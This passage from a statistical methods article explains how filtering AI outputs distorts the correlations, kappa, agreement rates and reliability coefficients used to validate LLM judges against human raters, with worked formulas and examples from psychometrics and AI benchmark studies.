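The same calculation works for best-of-n with a different u. If prompts are equally hard, u is 0.70 for winners out of four and 0.59 for winners out of ten, as given in the previous section, so a ρ of 0.60 falls to 0.46 and 0.40 respectively. Best-of-10 discards as many outputs as a top-tenth cutoff but lowers the correlation less, because the best of ten weak answers still gets through and keeps some low scores in the sample.

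The formula also covers range widening, where u is above 1. Discarding every output within half a standard deviation of the average judge score removes the middle 38% and raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.68. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), humans rated 300 of 2,500 outputs, which the researchers chose by dividing outputs into thirds by judge score. They warn that the deliberately widened range raises agreement on this subset. For one trait, guardedness, the correlation across models was 0.78 when humans and judges scored the same 300 outputs and 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. Widening is only one possible reason for the difference, because scoring the same outputs also raises agreement. Equal draws from exact thirds would barely widen the range, so widening it substantially would take extra draws from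 the top and bottom.

### When the filter uses another score

Predicting the correlation after indirect selection requires three correlations from before filtering: ρxy between the judge (X) and humans (Y), ρxz between the judge and the filter (Z), and ρyz between humans and the filter. The derivation makes the same two assumptions about how X and Y each depend on Z. It also assumes that the relation between the parts of X and Y that Z does not predict is the same at every value of Z.

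Split each score into a part that follows Z and a part that does not. In standardized units, the judge's score is ρxz × Z plus a remainder, and the human rating is ρyz × Z plus a remainder. The covariance of X and Y is the sum of two pieces, ρxzρyz from what both share with the filter and ρxy − ρxzρyz from the two remainders. A filter on Z leaves the remainders alone and reduces the variance of Z from 1 to u². Write k = 1 − u² for the share of Z's variance that the filter removes. The covariance falls to ρxy − kρxzρyz, the variance of X to 1 − kρxz², and the variance of Y to 1 − kρyz². Hence

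r = (ρxy − kρxzρyz) / √((1 − kρxz²)(1 − kρyz²))

If Z is the judge's own score, then ρxz = 1 and ρyz = ρxy, and this reduces to the formula for direct selection.

For a filter that keeps the top fifth of a normal Z, k is 0.78. Take a judge that correlates at 0.6 with humans and at 0.7 with the filter, and a filter that correlates at 0.5 with humans. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.78 × 0.35 = 0.327, the denominator is √(0.618 × 0.805) = 0.705, and r is 0.46. Other combinations behave very differently:

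| ρxy (judge and humans) | ρxz (judge and filter) | ρyz (humans and filter) | r after keeping the top fifth on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The correlation rises in the bottom row because the filter measures something that people care about and the judge does not score. Suppose a judge scores only style, a filter checks facts, and readers want both. Among raw answers, factual errors change the readers' ratings in ways that the judge cannot predict. Once the filter has removed most of the errors, the remaining differences in readers' ratings are mostly about style, so the correlation rises even though the judge has not changed. The correlation also rises when the filter measures something that affects the judge's scores but that readers do not care about. For example, if a judge overrates long answers and readers do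 not care about length, a filter on length removes some of the judge's errors.

A filter that resembles the judge does the opposite. It removes the very differences that let the judge predict human ratings and leaves the judge's errors in place. The effect is clearest when the filter is as good as the judge, with both correlating at 0.60 with humans, and only the resemblance between them varies:

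| Filter's correlation with the judge | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with humans, top fifth kept | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The same judge's correlation with human raters can thus fall anywhere from 0.33 to 0.71 after filters of equal quality and strictness. The judge is likely to resemble the filter closely when both come from the same base model or learned from the same preference data.

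Filtering on the judge's own score usually lowers its correlation with human ratings more than filtering on a related score. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which X, Y and Z all correlate at 0.50 with one another and the filter keeps the top half. If X is the judge's score, Y the human rating and Z the related score, the correlation between X and Y falls to 0.33 when the filter selects on X and to 0.41 when it selects on Z.

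As the filter on Z gets stricter, the correlation approaches its value among outputs with the same filter score, given by the formula at k = 1. For the three rows of the earlier table, these limits are 0.40, −0.37 and 0.58. A stricter filter on X would instead push the correlation towards zero.

### Finding the numbers to put in

A team can measure k and ρxz without human ratings by running the filter and the judge on a batch of raw outputs. Measuring ρyz is harder because it requires human ratings of outputs that the filter would have stopped. Without those ratings, it makes sense to try a range of values. If ρxy = 0.6, ρxz = 0.7 and the filter keeps the top fifth of outputs, ρyz values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give an r of 0.58, 0.46 and 0.35, respectively. This range is wide, but it may be enough to show whether the question justifies collecting a new sample.

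After a filter on Z, the formula for direct selection can predict the wrong correlation, even if it uses the actual ratio of the judge's spread after filtering to its spread before. *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook, gives this ratio for X, which is √(1 − kρxz²) in the notation used here. In the top row of the table with three cases, the ratio is 0.79, and the direct formula would predict 0.51 where the right answer is 0.46. In the middle row, the ratio is 0.71, and the direct formula would predict 0.30 where the right answer is −0.07.

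How far the correlation moves depends on how the filter relates to human ratings. *Indirect Selection* simulates a filter that correlates at 0.80 with the judge's scores and removes roughly the bottom 31% of outputs. (The simulation uses generic variables rather than judges and raters, but the arithmetic is the same.) When the filter was related to human ratings only through the judge's scores, the correlation between scores and ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.42. When the filter also correlated at 0.80 with the ratings, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25. In that second case, keeping only the outputs more than one standard deviation above or below the filter's mean raised the correlation to 0.74.

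### Sign reversal and Berkson's paradox

In the middle row, a judge that agrees moderately with people across all outputs disagrees with them slightly on the outputs that pass the filter. According to Sackett and colleagues, the sign can change only if ρxzρyz is larger than ρxy, and here 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 exceeds 0.4. The filter must also be strict enough. With these numbers, the correlation turns negative when the filter keeps less than about the top 35%. Selection on X alone can shrink a correlation but never reverse it, because the slope does not change. *Sign changes when correcting range restriction* gives numerical examples of reversal under indirect selection and under selection on several scores at once.

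The reversal is a form of Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have some other reason to be in hospital, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Diabetes and gallbladder disease can therefore appear negatively correlated among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

Filtering AI outputs can create the same kind of misleading correlation as in the hospital patients. If a filter selects answers by the sum of their style and correctness scores, the badly written answers that pass are mostly correct, just as admitted applicants with poor test scores had excellent grades. If the judge mainly rewards style and the human raters mainly reward correctness, the filtered answers that the judge scores low tend to be ones the raters like. This pattern is real in the filtered sample, but it doesn't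 show that the judge ranks raw outputs backwards.

The effect is strongest when the filter selects on the sum of the same two scores that are later correlated. Sackett and colleagues simulated two scores with a correlation of 0.50 and kept the top half by sum, which reduced the correlation to 0.05. The same filter moved uncorrelated scores to −0.47. For a filter that keeps the top 30%, their appendix lists −0.148 for scores that started at 0.50, but their formula and inputs give −0.11. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated selecting the top fifth and got −0.71 in one draw of 1,000 applicants, while the formula gives −0.64.

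Unequal weights reduce the drop. When one score counted three times as much as the other, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13, and at ten times it fell to 0.25. Separate cutoffs lowered the correlation much less than a cutoff on the sum. Sackett and colleagues removed the bottom quarter on one score and then the bottom third of the remainder on the other, so that half survived as before, and the correlation was 0.35. Under separate cutoffs, a strong score cannot make up for a weak one, so the trade-off that causes Berkson's paradox hardly arises.

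Sackett and colleagues treat this kind of sum as impossible when one of the two scores is the outcome, because an employer cannot select applicants on job performance that has not happened yet. In an AI pipeline, however, a team could choose which answers to publish by averaging the judge's score with an editor's rating, and later validate the judge on the published answers using those same ratings.

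Sackett and colleagues also report a case from Belgian medical and dental schools, where about 30% of candidates passed an entrance process combining several tests. Among 1,787 students who passed, cognitive ability scores correlated at −0.07 with grades in science courses. Correcting for the selection gave 0.16. That figure is an estimate, because nobody could observe what grades the rejected candidates would have earned. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when the American air force let 1,036 men begin pilot training regardless of their test scores. Carretta and Ree report that one test correlated negatively with success among the men who would have met the later entry standard, but positively among the whole group.

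### When two judges swap places

A filter that resembles one of two judges can make the better judge look worse than the other. Suppose a reward model keeps the top fifth of answers, and its scores correlate at 0.7 with human ratings. Judge A, built from the same base model, correlates at 0.9 with the reward model, while Judge B, built from a different one, correlates at 0.4.

| | Correlation with humans, all outputs | Correlation with the filter | Correlation with humans, top fifth kept |
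|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

A team that tested both judges on filtered answers would choose Judge B. B is better for ranking those answers because it adds information the filter has not used, but Judge A is better for grading raw outputs.

Carretta and Ree describe the same error in an invented hiring case. A company selects trainee managers with a test of general mental ability and later tries out a leadership test on the people it hired. Among them, the leadership test correlates at 0.35 with job performance and the ability test at 0.29, so a psychologist prefers the leadership test. After correction for selection, the correlations are 0.40 for the leadership test and 0.46 for the ability test. The ability test had looked weaker because the company had hired on it, which left much less variation in ability scores among the trainees.

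The weights inside a filter can produce a similar distortion. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated students whose later performance depended equally on a test score and on research experience. The two traits were unrelated, and each correlated at 0.5 with performance. The simulation admitted the top 23% of students, ranked by a sum that gave the test twice the weight of experience. Among those admitted, the test score had no significant correlation with performance. In the lower half of the admitted group, the correlation was clearly negative, because high test scores had let in students with little experience. Small's performance equation was curved, but the straight-line formula gives similar results, predicting correlations among admitted students of about 0.08 for the test and 0.36 for experience.

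Small concludes that a strong correlation among admitted students may mean that admissions gave that trait too little weight. Similarly, a judge that does well on filtered outputs may be measuring something the filter neglects. That would be a good reason to add the judge to the filter, but only weak evidence that it is the better judge overall.

### Selection on the human rating

When the filter is the human rating, the formula for direct selection still applies with X and Y swapped, as *Direct Selection* notes. Keeping the top fifth by human rating lowers a correlation from 0.60 to 0.33, exactly as keeping the top fifth by the judge's score does.

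Filtering on X changes the correlation but not the line that predicts ratings from judge scores, so a team can still estimate the slope from filtered data. Filtering on Y flattens the line. In this example, a difference of one original standard deviation in the judge's score predicts a difference of 0.60 in human ratings before filtering and only 0.18 afterwards. Mendoza and colleagues point out that indirect selection generally distorts the slope as well as the correlation.

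The editor who approves an answer seldom also rates it for the validation study, so the editor's rating is usually a filter score Z that is related to the validation rating but not identical to it. If the two people's ratings correlate at 0.7, and the judge correlates at 0.6 with each of them, keeping only the fifth of answers that the editor rated highest lowers the judge's correlation with the validation rater from 0.60 to 0.41. The drop would be larger if the two people agreed perfectly.

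Small also simulated selection on the outcome by admitting everyone and analyzing only the top 5%, 2% or 1% by later performance. Correlations between the entry measures and performance were again lower than in the full group, and the two unrelated measures became negatively correlated, as before. Small was responding to a study that found widely varying physics test scores among astronomers who had won competitive fellowships and concluded that the test did not predict success. A validation set assembled from a product's best-received answers has the same weakness because it is also selected on the outcome.

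Selecting on both scores at once lowers the correlation even more. In the SAT and ACT data, requiring more than 1200 on the SAT and more than 29 on the ACT reduced the correlation from 0.66 to 0.25. Neither formula covers this case, because a cutoff on both scores changes both the regression line and the scatter around it.

### Where the predictions fail

The formulas can be badly wrong when the relation between judge scores and human ratings is curved. For example, a judge's scores may separate poor answers from average ones but not average answers from excellent ones. Human ratings then rise with the judge's score up to the average and level off above it. With a suitable amount of scatter, the correlation is 0.60 over all outputs but zero among the top fifth by judge score, because those outputs all lie on the flat part. If ratings are instead flat below the average score and rise above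 it, the overall correlation is still 0.60, but the correlation among the top fifth is 0.62. The formula predicts 0.33 for the top fifth in both cases.

These two curves are extreme, but milder ones are plausible. Gui and colleagues found that in some of the coding tests they ran, the answers with the highest reward-model scores were correct less often than average. *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* found that the correction for direct selection is very sensitive to even moderate departures from a straight line. The best check is to sort unfiltered outputs into bands by judge score and plot the average human rating in each band. Filtered outputs alone are not enough because they show only the part of the line above the cutoff.

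Uneven scatter around the line is another source of error. With ρ = 0.60 and the top fifth kept, the correlation after filtering is 0.33 if the scatter is even. If the variance of ratings around the line is half the usual amount among high-scoring outputs, the correlation is 0.44, and if it is twice the usual amount, the correlation is 0.24.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between judges and people depends on the quality of what they rate. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair held the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from software, and a version cleaned up by a language model. Judge and human ranked the samples similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness, but the judge put the gap between raw and refined code 2.8 times higher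 than the human did. Nearly all of the disagreement concerned the raw code, so a sample of refined code alone would have hidden most of it. The evidence is thin, though, and a consistent difference in level between two kinds of output is not the same as greater random scatter.

A filter may also work differently from its description. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, consider it most realistic that the straight-line assumption and the stated selection rule fail together. For example, if reviewers can override an automatic gate and they rescue low-scoring answers that they think are good, the survivors with low judge scores have unusually high human ratings. This flattens the slope and lowers the correlation more than a filter on X alone would.

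Coarse scales and ceilings also break the assumptions. A five-point scale can't score an answer above 5, so the line must level off near the top, where filtered outputs lie. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge of business advice hit this ceiling on actionability but still had an overall correlation of 0.715 with the experts' consensus.

A floor effect, where scores bunch near the bottom of the scale, distorts correlations in a similar way. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) tested models on Japanese school examinations and compared the accuracy that human graders and GPT-4o assigned to each model's open-ended answers. Across models, the two correlated at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics. In Japanese the correlation was about zero, or −0.60 without the open-weight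 models. The researchers point to the narrow range of human-graded accuracies, all near 25%, and to the small number of questions. With only four questions, chance alone could account for much of the result, so the negative figure is weak evidence of the kind of reversal Berkson described.

The formula can underestimate the drop in correlation when raters use pass-or-fail labels, the coarsest scale. Suppose judge scores correlate at 0.60 with people's underlying opinions, but raters record only whether an answer is good, and half of all answers are. The judge's score then correlates at 0.48 with the label. Among the fifth of answers with the highest judge scores, the correlation is 0.18, while the formula, starting from 0.48, predicts 0.25. The prediction is too high because filtering raises the share of good answers to 84%, which leaves few bad ones in the sample. Pfaffel and colleagues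 stress that, because selection raises this share, the success rate in a selected group overstates the base rate. The same shift in the mix of labels also changes agreement rates and kappa.

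## Read agreement rates, kappa and reliability on filtered outputs

A filter that lowers a judge's correlation with human ratings can raise its agreement rate on the same outputs. Someone who sees only one of these figures may conclude that the judge has improved or worsened when it has not changed.

Suppose humans would label half of 1,000 raw outputs good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ones (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the bad ones (its specificity). The middle column below describes 1,000 outputs that have passed a quality gate, which raised the share of good outputs to 90% without changing the judge's error rates. In the right-hand column, the gate has also removed the obvious failures, so the remaining bad outputs are hard to spot and the judge rejects only half of them.

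| | Raw outputs | 90% good | 90% good, only hard failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, judge passes | 450 | 810 | 810 |
| Good, judge rejects | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Bad, judge passes | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Bad, judge rejects | 400 | 80 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 76% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Good outputs among the judge's rejections | 11% | 53% | 64% |

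The agreement rate is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of good and bad outputs. It rises in the middle column because this judge agrees with human raters more often on good outputs than on bad ones, and good outputs now make up a larger share of the sample. The same gate would lower the agreement rate for a judge with higher specificity than sensitivity.

Kappa falls for a different reason. If p is the base rate (the share of good outputs) and q is the share that the judge passes, then

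κ = 2p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the human labels. It shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 when the share of good outputs rises from 50% to 90%, which is range restriction for a binary label. The denominator shrinks by less, so kappa falls. The fall from 0.70 to 0.53 comes entirely from the mix of outputs, and the further fall to 0.34 comes from the judge's poorer performance on hard failures. If the filter has not distorted sensitivity and specificity, readers can use them to separate these two causes, which they cannot do from kappa alone. A later section covers that distortion.

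Kappa is useless if the gate used the judge's own verdict, because even a much better judge would get zero. The judge in the example passes 550 raw outputs, of which 450 are good. On a validation sample of those 550, the agreement rate is 82% but kappa is exactly zero, because the judge gave every output the same label and so agrees with the human rater only as often as chance predicts.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, the annotators' kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one of them gave every item the same label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found the same problem in RewardBench. Its usual loading script puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is zero for every judge. After they shuffled the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62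 to 0.90.

### The kappa paradox

Statisticians have argued since 1990 about the kappa paradox, in which two raters agree on nearly everything but have a low kappa because one label dominates. In a second paradox, kappa can be higher when raters use the labels at different rates, even if they agree equally often. Suppose humans pass 850 of 1,000 outputs and a judge agrees with them on 800. Kappa is 0.22 if the judge also passes 850, but 0.49 if it passes only 650.

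Both results make sense, despite the name. The judge that passes 850 outputs catches only 50 of the 150 bad ones. The stricter judge catches all 150 but also rejects 200 good outputs, and a team that needs to catch bad outputs might well prefer it. The low kappas in the earlier table also reflect a real difference in how reliable rejections are. About one rejection in nine is a mistake on raw outputs, but more than half are mistakes after the gate, so a rejection there is much weaker evidence that an output is bad.

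Many researchers nevertheless replace kappa when one label dominates. The most popular substitute is the AC1 coefficient, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presents as more stable. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, Pₑ. With two labels,

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term cannot exceed 0.5. Kappa's chance term can approach 1, which Gwet considers a mistake. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* shows how much the choice matters. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757.

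*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites work on both sides of the dispute. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa, which helps when samples are small and labels are lopsided. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 models chance agreement differently, so it measures something different and does not fix kappa.

Their objection is important for filtered outputs. The table below applies AC1 and the simpler prevalence-adjusted kappa (twice the agreement rate, minus one) to the same three samples. The last column is for a judge that passes everything when 90% of outputs are good.

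| | Raw outputs | 90% good | 90% good, only hard failures left | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

For the judge that misses half of the bad outputs, both substitutes are higher on filtered outputs than on raw ones, and they are higher still for a judge that catches nothing. They may be suitable for checking that two annotators apply an imbalanced label consistently, but they are a poor choice for validating a judge meant to find rare bad outputs.

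Researchers who replace kappa with AC1 can also misread the result if they interpret it on the Landis and Koch scale, which was written for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, reported AC1 because most of its quality-control decisions were "acceptable", and used the scale to call values from 0.782 to 0.947 substantial to near-perfect. The lowest value came from surgery videos, where annotators agreed on 83% of decisions. If they chose between two labels, those figures imply a kappa of only about 0.2 or 0.3, which is fair at best on the same scale.

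*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain agreement rate alongside kappa and a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, because some of its labels are almost always "no". Publishing the four counts in the table would be even better, because readers could then compute any statistic and compare the judge with one that passes everything.

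### High agreement, few faults found

A high agreement rate can mean little when faults are rare, as a study of grammar benchmarks shows. These benchmarks consist of minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one grammatical respect and only one is meant to be acceptable. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the intended answer, so benchmark makers pay people to check the pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether language models could do the checking instead.

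Tang and Qu used 348 pairs of English sentences, each judged by about 20 people. For 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. Three language models judged the same pairs, and Tang and Qu scored them against the majority human choice. For comparison, they drew panels of one, three and five people from the same data and scored each panel against the remaining people.

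| Validator | Agreement with the majority | Share of unsupported pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, choosing between sentences | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93.4% | 44% |

The language models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five did, but they found far fewer unsupported pairs than a single person. A program that accepted every pair would agree with people on about 94.5% of them, so the models' agreement rates are not evidence that they can check pairs. The shares in the last column are imprecise because there were only 19 unsupported pairs, but the models' low detection rates are hard to explain by chance.

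Asking a model to rate each sentence separately raised detection to 38% to 52%, but also produced many false alarms. Across the English pairs and a larger set in Quebec French, the models flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of people supported.

These false alarms would distort any later evaluation. Tang and Qu ran ten open language models on the pairs. Among pairs people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those that one validating model had flagged than on those it had accepted. Removing everything it flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. On the French benchmark, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people had failed to support only 85 of them. Most of the rest were sound questions that language models find difficult. The researchers fixed the whole procedure in advance for a replication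 on Dutch pairs, where accuracy was again lower on flagged pairs, by 13.4 points.

A filter built from a language model may therefore tend to remove the cases on which language models and people differ, as well as changing the share of good outputs. A judge validated on the remaining outputs would look better than it is.

### Leaving out unclear cases

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose between two answers or called a tie. Each judge's agreement rate was 33.8 to 41.3 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time and had the highest kappa, 0.511.

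Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511 to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three equally common labels. But with chance agreement of one third, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 69%, far too high for balanced labels. The researchers also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it, as the table of 1,000 outputs shows.

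A more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. The agreement rate excludes comparisons the experts called ties, while kappa probably includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on 67% of all comparisons. Roughly half of Gemini's 34-point gap would then come from excluding ties, and the other half from the correction for chance. The gap was much smaller on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner. Gemini's agreement rate there was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898, close to what the usual chance correction for two balanced labels would give.

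Leaving out ties is common, and it's harmless if everyone compares judges on the same remaining pairs. But agreement on those pairs doesn't measure how well a judge will handle close pairs in use. A team that reports agreement without ties should at least say how many ties it left out.

Removing weak annotators also raises agreement, and the higher figure is sometimes a better estimate of the judge's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels, a judge labels 90% of outputs correctly, an annotator labels 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of outputs. With an annotator who is right 95% of the time instead, agreement rises to 86%, which is closer to the judge's actual 90%. The 74% figure was too low because most of the annotator's mistakes counted as disagreements with the judge.

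Screening annotators by their agreement with the judge can distort the agreement rate. *ProactBench* preregistered a check that workers failed if their weighted kappa with the judge was below 0.10. Only one worker was affected, so the harm was slight, but a stricter cutoff could have removed anyone who saw the task differently from the judge.

*ProactBench* also reports a weighted kappa of 0.59 for majority labels, compared with 0.50 over all individual ratings. The researchers required three ratings for a majority label, and only 45 of the 60 sampled responses had them. The increase may come mostly from majority votes cancelling individual errors, but the 0.59 figure still leaves out a quarter of the sample.

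Screening raters before a study changes the human standard that a judge must meet. *Judge's Verdict* set its human baseline with professional annotators who had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before continuing. A team with unscreened raters should expect less agreement among them, and probably between them and the judge.

### Reliability measured from the judge's scores alone

Some teams avoid human labels by borrowing reliability statistics from educational testing. One of these, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, applies when a judge marks each output against a checklist of yes-or-no items. It measures how consistently the items separate better outputs from worse ones:

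KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / σ²]

Here K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of outputs that meet item j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. If the outputs are all about equally good, the totals vary only as much as they would if the items were unrelated. The fraction is then close to 1, so KR-20 is close to zero, even if every verdict is correct.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this with 210 short answers to science questions. Zhu wrote the answers to include specific items from a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the 0.52 does not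 measure the judge's reliability.

The near-match was partly luck, because Haiku's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised KR-20. If the errors had occurred independently at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47.

Zhu then varied how much simulated answers differed in quality, while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 rose from 0.007 when the answers had the same underlying quality to 0.679 when quality varied most. The judge's errors had less influence. With the widest range of answers, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04, although an increase to 30% lowered it by 0.46. KR-20 was about the same for a judge with 20% errors on a wide range of answers (0.457) as for one with 10% errors on a somewhat narrower range (0.451).

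A quality gate narrows the range, so KR-20 will usually be lower on filtered outputs than on raw ones. To tell whether a low value comes from the outputs or the judge, Zhu recommends computing the same coefficient from correct labels for the same answers. If that value is also low, the narrow range is at least part of the explanation. This method requires some labels, which removes much of the coefficient's appeal, but a team that has labels can report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an item. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which describes its leniency far better than a coefficient of 0.52 does.

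### Human raters agree less on filtered outputs

Filtering narrows the range of quality that human raters can agree about, so their agreement with each other on filtered outputs is too low to serve as a standard for raw outputs. Low agreement among humans is therefore a weak excuse for a low judge–human correlation.

Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, studied this effect in the workplace, where two supervisors rate the same employees. Companies have already rejected weak applicants and sometimes dismissed weak employees, so those who remain are more alike. The researchers corrected for this with the Kelley–Otis formula,

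R = 1 − u²(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between two raters in the restricted group, R is the correlation in the full group, and u is the restriction ratio for the ratings. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are as large after selection as before and remain unrelated to true quality. For ratings of overall performance that researchers had collected, the average correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.69 after correction. The correction may well be too small. About 78% of the studies in the database gave no sign of restriction, and Salgado and Moscoso made no adjustment to those.

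The same formula can predict how a filter affects agreement between human raters. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.80 over raw outputs, the judge correlates at 0.60 with each person, and the filter keeps the top fifth by the judge's score. As the previous section showed, the judge's correlation with each person falls to 0.33. The variance of human ratings falls to 72% of its original value, so the correlation between the two people falls to 1 − 0.20 / 0.72 = 0.72.

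Researchers often try to remove the effect of rater error by dividing the judge–human correlation by the square root of the human–human correlation. The result estimates how well the judge would correlate with perfectly reliable ratings:

| | Raw outputs | Top fifth by judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Human and human | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Judge and perfectly reliable rating | 0.60 / √0.80 = 0.67 | 0.33 / √0.72 = 0.39 |

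The division corrects for noise in the human ratings but not for the effect of the filter. A team that reported 0.39 as the judge's "true" correlation would still be reporting a figure far below the 0.67 correlation on raw outputs.

Reporting the judge–human correlation as a share of the human–human correlation does not correct for filtering either. That share is 75% before filtering and 46% afterwards. A different filter can raise it. If the filter selects the top fifth of outputs on a score that correlates at 0.5 with human ratings and not at all with the judge, the judge–human correlation rises to 0.67 while the human–human correlation falls to 0.75. The judge would then seem to have reached 89% of human performance.

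Salgado and Moscoso cite simulations in which selection directly on the ratings lowered reliability the most. An AI evaluation team selects this way when it keeps outputs that one rater scored highly and then uses the same scores to help measure human agreement. The Kelley–Otis formula then no longer fits, because outputs that the rater overrated are more likely to be kept, which makes the rater's errors smaller than usual and no longer independent of quality. A new rating by the same person, or ratings from two people who had no part in the selection, would avoid the problem.

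### Why fixed pass marks do not transfer

*Judge's Verdict* required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of its 54 judges passed. The threshold came from a convention that calls such correlations very strong. Four models produced the 1,994 answers, working with no supporting documents, with retrieved passages, or with the correct reference passages, so the answers probably varied a great deal in accuracy. The same threshold would be much harder to meet on more uniform answers.

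The formula for direct selection shows roughly how much harder it is to reach a correlation of 0.80 on filtered outputs. All 36 judges had correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. If a filter removed the fifth of answers that each judge scored lowest, only six or seven judges would be expected to stay above 0.80. This estimate is rough because human scores took only three values, but the correlations would clearly fall. On a sample that contained only the top fifth, a judge would need a correlation of about 0.94 over all outputs to reach 0.80. A judge with a correlation of 0.60 would also reach 0.80 if the sample included enough extreme cases to make the standard deviation of its scores 1.8 times as large.

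Fixed marks for kappa have the same weakness. Applying a mark of 0.60 to the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested gives these results:

| Benchmark | Range of kappa | Judges at or above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0 of 21 |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 10 of 21 |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 21 of 21 |

Differences in spread and label mix are only part of the reason. MT-Bench measures preference, while JudgeBench measures objective correctness, and a judge can be better at one than the other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Still, a team that required "kappa above 0.60" for release could approve or reject every one of these judges depending on which benchmark it chose.

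The verbal scales attached to kappa do not solve this problem. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, reproduces two such scales but calls them only a guide. Reliability coefficients have conventional cutoffs too. Zhu criticizes Choi and colleagues for concluding that a model is unfit to judge if its reliability is below 0.7. That coefficient is also higher when the samples vary more, so the same model could pass on one set of samples and fail on another.

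A pass mark makes sense for a named population and a fixed way of sampling from it. A team can then base the mark on the harm wrong decisions would cause, for example by setting the largest share of bad outputs it would tolerate letting through. It can also compare two judges on the same sample without a pass mark, though the previous section showed that a filter can reverse their ranking.

### Statistics that depend less on spread

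Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human rating, in points on the scale. Unlike a correlation, it does not automatically change with the range of scores. The regression slope is the average rise in human ratings for each extra point from the judge. It does not automatically change with the range either, as long as the filter uses only the judge's score.

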